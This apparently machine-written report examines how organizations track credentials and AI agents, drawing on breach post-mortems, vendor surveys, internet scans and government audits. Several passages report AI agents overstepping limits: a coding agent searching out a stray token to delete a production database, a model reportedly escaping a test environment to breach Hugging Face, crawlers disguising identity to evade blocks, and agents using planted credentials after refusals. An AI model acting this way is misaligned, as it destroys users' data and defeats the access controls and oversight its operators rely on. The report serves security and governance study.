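An inventory would still have been useful afterwards. Google's first warning, on August 26, concerned Drift's connection to Salesforce. Two days later Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen. Customers without a good inventory had to work out what they had connected before they could start revoking tokens. No customer needed an inventory for Salesforce itself, because Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked all of Drift's tokens there on August 20.

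Better records might also have helped Salesloft. While the intruders had access to its GitHub account, they added a guest user, whom Salesloft could have spotted by comparing the account's users with a list of approved ones. Even the quarterly check that CIS recommends might have caught this, since the intruders had access from March to June. A quarterly check would have been too slow at Cloudflare, where the intruder's fake employee account lasted a week. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account, so a forgotten credential may have played a part after all.

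### Certificates that expired

A forgotten certificate causes a different kind of trouble because it stops working on its expiry date. Hundreds of services at Epic Games used a certificate to communicate with one another, and it expired at noon UTC on April 6, 2021. Players could not log in to Fortnite or Rocket League, and purchases failed.

Epic Games' *Expiration Date 4-6-2021* explains that the company monitored its certificates by network zone, and that the zone containing the expired certificate was missing from the monitoring system. Staff reported the problem within six minutes and had a new certificate in 37. By then, a bug had caused millions of copies of Epic's game launcher to retry their connections endlessly, sending 28 times the usual number of requests. Full recovery took more than five and a half hours.

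This is the clearest case of a gap in an inventory causing harm. If the monitoring system had covered the zone, it should have warned staff in time. Some Epic staff did know about the certificate, however. Earlier that year they had identified the work needed to renew it automatically, but the company had not made that work a priority. Epic says it had believed its monitoring gave more protection than it did.

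Other companies have had outages with certificates they were monitoring. At the search company Lucidworks, a monitoring test gave 30 days' warning in June 2026, but nobody acted on it. Later warnings never arrived because the link between two alert systems had failed unnoticed. The resulting outage lasted just over an hour, according to Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026).

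In April 2026, staff at the email-forwarding service ImprovMX made a mistake when replacing the credential used to renew certificates. Renewals began to fail, and an outside monitoring service gave no warning. Tse (2026) recounts in *Post Mortem* that customers could not send mail for about six hours in May, and that the company learned why from a report on a departing customer. Administrators therefore have some reason to be nervous about replacing credentials, because a mistake can break something weeks later.

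One advantage of expiry dates for a company with poor records is that an expired certificate causes a disruption that somebody has to fix. A forgotten key with no expiry date keeps working, so the company has no reason to look for it. Epic knew within minutes that something was wrong, whereas Microsoft took about two months to notice intruders who were using an application that still worked.

### An AI agent and a stray token

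In a case that the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to April 24, 2026, an AI agent used a token that nobody had meant it to have. The incident happened at PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental businesses, and its founder describes it in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file.

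Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let anyone who held it do anything else in the company's account at Railway, the firm that hosted the company's data. The agent's command deleted the live database and the backups stored beside it in nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. The newest available backup was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

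The two companies disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. They agree that the token could do much more than its purpose required.

PocketOS knew it had this token and what it was for. An inventory entry reading "manages web domains" would have understated what the token could do, just as the retailer's entry for sales-sync understated what that account could change. An entry listing the token's actual permissions would probably have prevented the loss, since Crane says the company would never have stored the token had it known them. A delay before deletion would have helped even if the entry was wrong, and Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying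 out deletions requested this way so that customers can undo them.

An ordinary script would have stopped at the credential problem because it uses only the credentials its developer gives it. A stray token in a file used to be harmless until a thief or a careless colleague found it. Now an agent with access to the file can also find the token and use it just to finish a task.

Agents can also leave credentials exposed. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent at the AI company Together AI published a credential in public code, and an intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and reached several credentials used by its services, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging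 Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) identifies the system as an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment.

### Would a complete inventory have prevented them?

The answer depends on what "complete" means. Under the earlier definition of coverage, a credential counts as listed even if its entry is wrong, so the table separates a list with full coverage from one whose entries are also accurate and up to date. The judgments are inferences from the published accounts, and the one about Microsoft is the least certain.

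| Incident | Full coverage alone | Full coverage and accurate entries |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | Probably, if the list fed the monitoring system | Probably |
| Microsoft | Unlikely without a record of permissions | Probably, if someone reviewed them |
| Cloudflare | No, staff knew of the credentials | Probably, if entries showed recent use |
| PocketOS | No, the founder had created the token | Probably, if the entry showed its full power |
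| Grafana Labs | No, unless staff replaced every token | Perhaps, if entries showed which workflows could reach each token |
| Salesloft Drift's customers | No | No, but revoking tokens would have been faster |
| Lucidworks | No | No, staff had a warning and did not act |

The companies also learned of the problem in different ways. Grafana Labs heard from an extortionist, ImprovMX from a customer's complaint, and many of Drift's customers from Google, Salesforce or Salesloft. Cloudflare, Microsoft and Epic discovered their own problems, but only after an intruder had been active or a service had failed. None of them found the credential in a routine review beforehand. Reviews may still work, because a credential caught in time never becomes an incident.

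### Forgotten credentials that did no harm

Most forgotten credentials probably never cause harm, and nobody publishes reports about the harmless ones. Suppose a thousand companies each have 50 forgotten accounts, and in one year five of the companies suffer a break-in through one. The risk that year is 1 in 10,000 per account and 1 in 200 per company. Someone who read only the five incident reports would overestimate the risk, because every forgotten account in them led to a break-in. The real figures could be much higher or lower, and they cannot be estimated from these incidents.

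Even harmful incidents mostly go unreported. In a survey by DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates and tools for managing them, more than a third of organizations said an expired certificate had caused an outage in the past year. If the true share is even a tenth of that, published accounts like Epic's cover only a tiny fraction of such outages.

The companies that do publish are also unusual. Most of those described here are technology firms, and several sell security products, so they have the skill to investigate an intrusion and a reputation to repair. Cloudflare could date its intruder's first probe to the second because it kept detailed logs. A company with worse records might never learn which credential an intruder had used, or that an intrusion had happened.

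## How well do organizations keep track of AI agents now?

Many companies have found AI agents that their security staff did not know about, and few say they have a complete list. But no published study appears to have measured coverage, the share of a company's agents that its inventory contains. The evidence comes from surveys of staff, scans for agents visible from the internet, and audits of government lists of AI uses. Together these sources are good evidence that agent inventories are often incomplete, but they are not enough to tell whether companies track agents worse than service accounts.

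### The survey behind the 82 percent figure

The most detailed survey is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). The Alliance collected 418 responses online from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

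Of the respondents, 82 percent said their organization had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year, and 41 percent said this had happened more than once. Yet 68 percent said they were highly confident in their visibility into agents. The most common places to find an unknown agent were internal automation or scripting environments (51 percent) and language-model platforms that let staff build custom assistants (47 percent).

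Eighty-two percent of enterprises had discovered unknown AI agents in the past, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced this result under the headline "82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments". If a security team found an agent in October and added it to the inventory, the agent was no longer unknown in January.

The share of companies with unknown agents today could be lower or higher than 82 percent. Companies that don't search for unlisted agents are unlikely to find any, so they aren't counted. Suppose two retailers each have five unlisted agents. One searches its systems and finds three, and the other doesn't search. Only the first would count toward the 82 percent, although it now has the more complete inventory.

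The figure is also a poor measure of how many agents each company missed, because a company is counted after a single discovery. Companies vary widely in how many agents they have. Law (2026) reports in *Salesforce* that organizations in the company's annual survey run 12 agents on average, while the eye-care company Alcon built more than 900 in under a year.

The survey's finding that 82 percent of companies had at least one surprise is compatible with companies missing many of their agents or hardly any. If every company had 12 agents, each with the same independent chance of surprising the security team, that chance would have to be about 13 percent to produce this result (1 − 0.18^(1/12)). If every company had 900 agents, a chance of only 0.2 percent per agent would be enough.

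In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 68 percent of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into AI agents and 82 percent had discovered an unknown agent, so at least half must have been in both groups. The Alliance calls this misplaced confidence. That seems likely for companies that had been surprised several times, but a team that has just searched its systems and listed the agents it found may have good reason to feel more confident than before.

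The answers about retiring agents are probably more reliable, since they concern companies' practices. Only 21 percent of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19 percent were highly confident that they fully retire them. More respondents, 59 percent, clearly documented each agent's purpose. Service accounts such as sales-sync also tend to get more care at setup than at retirement. The lack of a formal process doesn't show how many agents have outlived their use, because a company with five agents may remember to switch them off without one.

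### What the other surveys measured

Several other companies published survey results in 2026, and most of them sell tools for building or managing agents.

| Survey | Respondents | Result | Publisher or sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% discovered an unknown agent or workflow in the past year | Software for discovering agents (Token Security) |
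| IBM | Not stated | 18% keep a current and complete inventory of agents | Software for controlling agents |
| OutSystems | About 1,900 IT leaders | 12% have a central platform to manage sprawl | A platform for building agents |
| SAP LeanIX | 228 enterprise architects and IT decision-makers among its customers | 49% have at least partial visibility into agents in use or AI features | Software for mapping a company's systems |
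| Saviynt | 235 senior security leaders | 92% lack full visibility into AI identities | Software for managing identities |

The 18 percent figure is the closest of these to a measure of inventories. IBM gives it in an explainer on "agent sprawl" and credits its Institute for Business Value, without a date or a sample size. The figure may not come from the institute's survey of 2,000 technology executives, conducted from January to April 2026, because IBM (2026) does not mention it when announcing that survey. The closest result in the announcement is that 70 percent of executives said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, but this covers all technology, not only agents.

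Even if the 18 percent is accurate, the other 82 percent of organizations could have anything from no inventory to one missing a single agent. (The match with the Alliance's 82 percent is a coincidence.) IBM also doesn't explain how an organization would know that its inventory was complete.

The 12 percent figure in OutSystems' *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* refers to companies with a central platform, so it can't be used to estimate how many have an inventory of their agents. A company without a platform could keep a complete list of a dozen agents in a spreadsheet, and a company with one could still have half its agents running outside it.

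In the March 2026 SAP LeanIX survey, 49 percent of respondents had visibility, "even if only partial", into the agents in use or the AI features of existing applications. In a later article, SAP described this result as less than half of organizations having visibility into "an inventory of AI agents", but a person can see some agents without having an inventory.

The choice of respondents matters here too. Enterprise architects plan how a company's systems fit together, and according to SAP LeanIX they take part in managing agents at only 34 percent of the companies. A company's security team may be able to see agents that its architects can't. A more useful result is that 48 percent of the companies had not clearly defined who was responsible for managing agents, which makes it unclear who would keep an inventory up to date.

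Çıtak (2026) reports that a survey by Saviynt and the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders used the highest standard, "full visibility", and that 92 percent of organizations fell short of it. That standard is hard to meet, since probably few companies could claim full visibility even into their laptops.

The publishers also count different things as agents. Suppose the furniture retailer has three pieces of software that use a language model. A marketing assistant has built a helper that reads the sales figures, chooses a product to promote and drafts the email. A nightly script sends customer complaints to a model, which labels each one "delivery" or "quality". The accounting program has a new button that summarizes invoices. Of the three, only the marketing helper is an AI agent in the sense used so far, because it chooses its own actions.

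The Alliance's result covers any "AI agent or workflow", so its respondents might well have counted the complaints script. SAP LeanIX combined agents with AI features in applications, which would include the invoice button. A security chief thinking of Saviynt's "AI identities" might count credentials, and the marketing helper could have none of its own if it uses the assistant's login. The retailer could therefore correctly report any number from zero to three.

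We can't average the surveys or arrange them into a trend because their percentages describe different things (surprises, complete lists, central platforms, partial views and full views) and come from people with different jobs. Respondents in all five surveys reported some gap in what their companies could see, but most of the sponsors sold products meant to close such gaps.

### Forecasts of how many agents there will be

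Gartner (2026), a research firm, predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That would be more than a 10,000-fold increase. Gartner doesn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at this prediction.

Companies themselves expect much smaller increases. Organizations in the Salesforce survey expected to have 67 percent more agents within two years, which would take the average from 12 to about 20. IBM's executives expected a 38 percent increase by 2027. Gartner may be counting small assistants that employees make for themselves, while the executives may have been thinking of agents their departments had approved. Alcon's 900 agents show that a company can far exceed the survey average very quickly, but 900 is still far below 150,000.

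The difference between the forecasts matters a great deal for inventories. Suppose a company has a complete list of its agents at the start of a quarter, then retires no agents and adds nothing to the list for three months. At the growth rate in Gartner's forecast, the number of agents would multiply by about 2.15, so the list would cover only 46 percent of them by the end of the quarter. At the rate the Salesforce respondents expected, it would still cover 94 percent. A quarterly check might be good enough at the second rate but would be nearly useless at the first.

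### Counting agents from the internet

Security firms regularly scan the whole internet by contacting addresses and recording which software responds. They can count running copies of an agent program from these scans, without relying on what companies believe about themselves. The scans only find copies that are "exposed", meaning anyone on the internet can reach them.

Researchers have counted OpenClaw more often than any other agent. It is an open-source personal assistant that can connect to a user's email, calendar and other services. Its documentation advises against putting it directly on the public internet, but many people have done so. For *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched for the title of the program's control page and found 21,639 exposed copies on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most of the copies still required a secret token to use.

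Later counts disagree widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that in February the security firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies at 28,663 internet addresses, and that the number was still rising. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) puts SecurityScorecard's February peak at 135,000 and reports 63,070 copies from a March 31 search of Censys data. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a late March figure of more than 500,000.

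| Date in 2026 | Exposed copies of OpenClaw | Origin of the count |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys |
| February | 40,214, still rising | SecurityScorecard |
| February peak | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard |
| Late March | More than 500,000 | "Live checks" that *ASTELD* cites |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Censys data, searched by CyberDesserts |

The two counts from late March differ by a factor of eight, far more than a few days' growth or decline could explain. Part of the difference may come from how each scanner recognizes the program. Some scanners look for several technical traits in a computer's response, while others count only computers whose response includes the software's name. CyberDesserts notes that results from these two methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

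CyberDesserts interprets the change from 135,000 to 63,070 exposed copies as a real fall of about 53 percent, as owners responded to security warnings. Some of the fall is probably real, but the two numbers come from different firms, so part of the difference could be due to method. Even a real fall wouldn't mean that fewer agents were running. If an owner closes the program's connection to the internet, that copy disappears from the scan, but the agent keeps running with the same permissions.

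Censys's scans also miss agents that their owners reach through Cloudflare's tunneling service. All these counts therefore leave out some OpenClaw agents, and nobody knows how many.

The scans also don't show which copies are missing from an inventory. Many belong to hobbyists, who don't have one. A company could scan its own internet addresses to get the second source that a coverage test requires, then compare the results with its inventory. But as CyberDesserts points out, this would miss a copy of OpenClaw that an employee runs on a personal cloud account with a work password.

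Some organizations have had to ask their staff which AI agents they use. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at state-run enterprises and government agencies, and bank employees had to declare the copies they had already installed, presumably because the banks had no list of them.

Other scans count software related to agents. Censys's *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) reports that more than 294,000 internet addresses exposed at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Many of these tools are not agents, so the counts are better evidence of how fast companies and individuals are putting AI software online than of how many agents they run.

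The non-profit Shadowserver scans daily for 15 programs that use agents to find and break into vulnerable systems (*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026). It found about 4,200 exposed copies, according to Abdullahi's *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026). Criminals running these programs would be unlikely to register them, so even perfect company inventories would leave some agents unlisted.

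OpenClaw installations are easier to count by scanning than many other systems because they normally use the same port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections. *Exposed by Design* (2026) looked for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. These servers have no predictable port and no entry in the internet's directory of names. The researchers had to combine eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, specialist directories and records of newly issued certificates, and confirmed 640 servers over four rounds in July 2026. This count does not show how many servers they missed.

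Platforms where agents have accounts offer another way to count them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and within days a setup mistake had exposed its database. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), the database contained more than 32,000 registered agents. One person can register many agents, so researchers can't tell from this total how many people registered them. If a platform recorded who had registered each agent, researchers could calculate the number of agents per person and ask a sample of owners which agents they still recognized.

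### Whether agents identify themselves

Agents would be easier to track if they identified themselves to the systems they contact. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agent products and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

When a browser or an agent requests a web page, it sends a short text naming the software, and the website also sees the internet address the request came from. Only 7 of the 30 products have published stable names and address ranges that a website can check. Another 6 send a name resembling that of Google's Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so their traffic looks like a person's. If an employee at the furniture retailer used one of these six, the agent's requests would probably look like the employee's own browsing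 in the company's web logs.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its requests cryptographically. A website can verify the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature is good evidence of which product is acting, but it is not a full agent identifier, because an employer that finds a signed request in its logs still has to work out who started the agent.

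The researchers based the index on documents and did not test how the products behave, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI even though their makers haven't documented it. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The findings describe the products as of December 31, 2025, and developers may have changed them since.

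Documentation can also overstate how identifiable an agent is. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, publishes names for its web software. But Staufer and colleagues note that Cloudflare documented Perplexity crawlers using generic names to get around blocks, and that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

### Audits of government lists

US federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an outside auditor that works for Congress, checks some of these inventories. GAO doesn't sell tracking software, and its staff can read an agency's internal records, so its findings are stronger evidence than survey answers.

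GAO audited federal agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that 5 of 20 agencies had provided comprehensive information on every use they listed. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required details, such as whether a system was still in development, and two listed uses that they later decided were not AI. These are mostly faults in the entries, so they don't show how many AI uses were missing from the inventories.

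More recent audits did find AI uses missing from inventories. The IRS uses AI to help select tax returns for audit and answer taxpayers' questions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that the agency's inventory left out some of the ways it was using AI. GAO reviewed the internal and public versions of the inventory and related documents.

A second GAO report with the main title *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out in May and covered the Small Business Administration. The agency published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses that officials said were still in early development. The agency may have had little to report in the earlier years, but the public had no way to know that.

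These audits show that inventories can be incomplete even when the law requires them. They don't show what share of agents is recorded, because the inventories list uses of AI rather than individual agents. "Answering taxpayer questions" would be one entry whether the IRS used a simple chatbot, one agent or five hundred agents.

### How agents compare with service accounts

Existing data can't show whether organizations track AI agents worse than service accounts. Researchers would have to ask the same companies the same question about both, and nobody appears to have published such a study. Comparing figures from different studies can easily support either conclusion.

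Survey comparisons give conflicting pictures of whether companies look after agents better than non-human identities in general. In the Alliance's survey, 68 percent of respondents said they review their agents' permissions, while 45 percent of organizations in Sophos' survey said they rotate or audit their non-human identities regularly or continually. This would suggest that companies look after agents better. Agents look far worse in a comparison of Veza's and SAP LeanIX's figures, but Veza reports a share of accounts and SAP LeanIX a share of companies. Veza found that 8 percent of accounts had no human owner, while 48 percent of companies in the SAP LeanIX survey had not settled who was responsible for agents.

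The two categories also overlap. Suppose the furniture retailer's customer-support agent has its own service account, and the inventory correctly lists the account's owner and permissions. If the entry doesn't mention that an AI agent uses the account, the retailer is tracking the account but not the agent. A security team that later discovered the agent could truthfully report it as unknown.

A fair comparison would measure coverage of service accounts and AI agents in the same companies. Researchers could count most service accounts using the cloud platforms and other systems that manage them. No equivalent record exists for agents, so researchers would have to combine bills from model providers, records from agent-building tools and network logs. They would still miss some agents, such as those whose traffic looks like a person using Chrome.

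This would make agent inventories seem more complete than they are. If the retailer lists 40 real agents and the researchers find those 40 and 20 others, they would calculate coverage of 67 percent (40 of 60). If both the retailer and the researchers missed another 20 agents, the true figure would be 50 percent (40 of 80). The researchers could therefore find equal coverage for agents and service accounts even if the retailer was tracking its agents less well.

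## How far is an AI agent like a service account?

AI agents share most of the features that led companies to lose track of service accounts, so it is reasonable to expect unlisted agents too, but the history of service accounts is a poor guide to how many there will be. Agents are harder to describe accurately in an inventory, and many act under an employee's name. On the other hand, they cost money to run, and most of them probably leave records with a model provider. The number also depends on what a company counts as one agent, which is far less obvious than what counts as one service account.

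### The argument from precedent

The argument that companies will lose track of agents because they lost track of machine accounts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies lost track of many machine accounts.
2. This happened because the accounts were cheap to create, many teams created them, and no routine event closed them.
3. AI agents are also cheap to create, many teams create them, and no routine event closes them.
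4. So companies will lose track of many agents.

There is good evidence that companies lost track of machine accounts, though nobody has measured how fast. The explanation is less certain. It fits cases like sales-sync and the contrast with employees' accounts, which companies routinely close when people leave, but no study seems to have compared companies that differ in only one of these features.

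Companies may also have lost track of accounts because few managers cared about them. If so, they could keep better track of agents, which are already getting attention from governments. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries tell organizations to keep a registry of agents and periodically compare it with the agents that are live.

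Agents can be even easier to create than service accounts. Lena had to know how to write a script to make use of sales-sync, but an office worker can create an agent by adding a plug-in or switching on a feature in software the company already has. The Cloud Security Alliance compares this to "assembling a shortcut".

Responsibility for agents is also spread across teams. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey. Asked who was responsible for that access, 28 percent of respondents named the security team, 21 percent the developers, 19 percent the IT department and only 9 percent the team that manages identities.

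Routine events stop some agents but not others. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that agents have no equivalent of an employee joining, moving or leaving. This is true of an agent that runs every night under its own service account, which is as easy to forget as sales-sync. But many agents stop when they finish a task, and an agent that uses an employee's login loses its access when the company closes that login.

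### What makes agents harder to track

A service account usually belongs to a program that does the same thing every time. Surapani and colleagues contrast such programs with agents, which turn a goal into actions and pick their tools as they go. "Copies sales figures to the dashboard" would have fully described Lena's script, but a similar entry for an agent would give its task and not what it might do to complete it.

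In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change. An inventory entry reading "books gym classes" would have been correct for this agent but would not have shown that it could take these actions. Newer models don't necessarily follow their instructions more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that GPT-5.6 models went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did.

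Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent that can read customer files and send email can email those files to a stranger. With 10 tools, a reviewer has 45 pairs to consider (10 × 9 / 2), and an eleventh tool adds 10 more. The tools can also change after the review, which Surapani and colleagues call "tool-set drift". An agent approved for reading calendars might later gain access to payments, or an outside supplier might change what one of the agent's tools does. The agent's entry is then wrong, even though nobody has changed the agent's code. An agent may also pass work to a sub-agent that the entry doesn't mention.

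Agents can also acquire credentials that nobody gave them, as happened at PocketOS. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested this in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, using small models with limited access to a database. They planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6 percent), mostly after the database had refused one of their requests.

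That figure is low mainly because most agents never came across the credential. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. In a separate task designed to tempt them, the agents never found the credential, but they tried to guess an administrator's identity in 127 of 288 trials. The database refused every attempt. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found similar behavior in three larger, recent coding models, which used a colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of every 100 test sessions. An accurate inventory entry would have to include the credentials an agent could find as well as the ones it received.

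These differences mostly affect how accurate an entry is, but when an agent acts under a person's account, the company may not realize that an entry is missing. In the Aembit survey, 31 percent of organizations let agents operate under human identities and 43 percent used shared service accounts. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36 percent gave agents their own identity, and that many organizations used several of these approaches.

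If an agent at the furniture retailer uses a buyer's login to order fabric, the logs attribute the order to the buyer. If the retailer then compares its live accounts with its inventory, as CIS recommends, it finds nothing wrong, because the buyer's account is listed and belongs to a current employee. The same check would at least have turned up sales-sync as an account that nobody could explain.

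Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 68 percent of surveyed organizations "cannot very clearly distinguish" what agents do from what people do, so the figure may include organizations that can usually tell the difference.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes access tokens that avoid this confusion by naming both the employee and the agent. But many tools still rely on older methods. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, in which 53 percent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 percent used OAuth.

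### What makes agents easier to track

An unused service account can sit in a system for years at no cost, so the finance department has no reason to ask about it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a running agent needs computing power, which somebody has to pay for. If the retailer's support agent costs $2,000 a month, someone will eventually ask whose budget it comes from.

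Bills are much less useful for finding small agents. An agent that runs for 10 cents a night costs about $37 a year, which nobody is likely to question, but it could still delete a database. Two agents that share a key may appear as a single charge. If an employee pays for an assistant personally, the company gets no bill.

Most agents probably call models from a few large providers, so their requests pass through systems that keep records. These records are valuable because the agent doesn't write them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose own log contains three emails, while an independent gateway recorded four. Lim and Neo note that Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their internal traffic and discovered cases of agents overstepping their instructions.

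A provider's records would be less informative for the retailer. They could show that one of the retailer's keys made 5,000 requests last week, but probably not which department was responsible or whether the requests came from an agent or an ordinary script. Still, they would cover every program that used the retailer's keys, whether it ran on a cloud platform or a laptop. Service accounts have no shared record like this because each system keeps its own list.

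Agents that run on an organization's own hardware don't leave records with a provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Kaya and colleagues did so for all their tests, so no model provider has a log of them. Lim and Neo observe that many open-weight models aren't monitored the way large companies monitor theirs.

Whether a record of an agent's requests exists depends on where the model runs as well as on whether its files are public. Lim and Neo used the open-weight model Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting models, and those companies could keep logs. A retailer that ran its own central model server could log every request, and would then have better records than a provider could give it. The hardest agents to find are those using a small model on an unregistered computer.

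For now, such agents are often not very good. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, the small models completed only 8 to 26 percent of ordinary tasks on three of the nine database systems. Larger open-weight models do better but need expensive hardware, and buying it leaves a record. As small models improve, agents that run without leaving a bill or a provider's log will become more useful.

Companies can also use agents to search for other agents. A search agent could read thousands of scripts and identify which ones call a language model, which few security teams have time to do by hand. But it would need broad access to the company's systems and would miss anything outside them. It could find forgotten service accounts just as well, so it would improve both inventories but not necessarily make agents easier to track than service accounts.

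One advantage of agents in such a search is that their purpose is often written down in plain language. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes each OpenClaw agent as a folder that includes separate files for its identity, instructions, tools and user. Someone who found such a folder would probably learn more about the agent's purpose and owner than the administrator could learn about sales-sync from its logs.

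### What counts as one agent

A cloud platform determines what counts as one service account by giving each its own name. Agents have no comparable system. *Dalek* (2026) points out that whoever deploys the same model with the same instructions twice decides whether the result is one agent or two. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the configured agent, the running program and the permission a person has delegated. An inventory could count any of these, and one configured agent may run as thousands of programs at once.

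What should get its own entry in an agent inventory depends on what the inventory is for. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a registry to show who owns an agent, where it runs, what it may access and how it proves its identity. This suggests one entry for each configured agent that has its own owner, purpose or access and that the company could switch off separately.

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's actions and a responsible human "thin" identity. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which would sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that penalties could influence the right unit. Thick identity is much harder to establish. In one of their examples, an agent starts 17 copies of itself, and it is unclear whether the result is one agent or 18. An inventory can avoid this problem if the same person is responsible for the original and all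 its copies.

A saved agent that isn't running should have an inventory entry if someone could restart it with credentials that still work. It won't appear in bills or network logs, and its entry would look out of date if the inventory were compared with a list of live agents. Surapani and colleagues propose marking each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. The saved agent would be marked suspended until the company revoked its access, then retired.

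An agent that restarts every day should keep one entry rather than get a new one each time. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) describes test agents that began 32 separate conversations, each time loading their identity from a saved file. Only the saved material persisted between them. If the owner changes the model, instructions or tools, the entry can stay the same, but the company should review it again. Otherwise the owner could replace every part of the agent over time while keeping the original approval.

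Two agents that share a key should have separate inventory entries, each noting the shared key. A list of keys would show only one entry for both agents, and revoking that key would stop both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own keys, which would avoid this problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and recommends a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, so that investigators can tell which copy acted. Those identifiers belong in the activity logs, because an inventory that listed every copy would change constantly.

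An employee's personal assistant is the hardest case. Suppose a salesperson at the retailer pays for an assistant and connects it to her company mail. The retailer doesn't own the assistant and may be unable to switch it off, but the retailer is responsible for the mailbox and can cut off the assistant's access. The assistant should therefore have an entry, with the salesperson as its owner. When she leaves, closing her mail account will end the assistant's access, though it may keep copies of messages it has already read.

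These choices can completely change how good an inventory looks. Suppose the retailer has built five agents:

- The support agent starts a new run for each of 200 complaints a day, and 20 of these runs are in progress at noon.
- The pricing agent runs once each night.
- Two stock agents share a key and run all day.
- A marketing agent is saved but not running.

Another 30 employees have personal AI assistants that are connected to company mail and also run all day. The inventory lists the five agents the retailer built but none of these assistants.

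| What the retailer counts | Total | Listed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys it issued for agents | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Agents it built | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| All agents, including personal assistants | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| Runs in progress at noon | 52 | 22 | 42% |
| Runs during the day | 233 | 203 | 87% |

With one entry for each configured agent, coverage is 14 percent, but a retailer that counted keys would think its inventory was complete.

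AI agents can differ from service accounts just as much in practice. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) describes one researcher who had 17 configured agents and accumulated 4,309 main-session files in 115 days.

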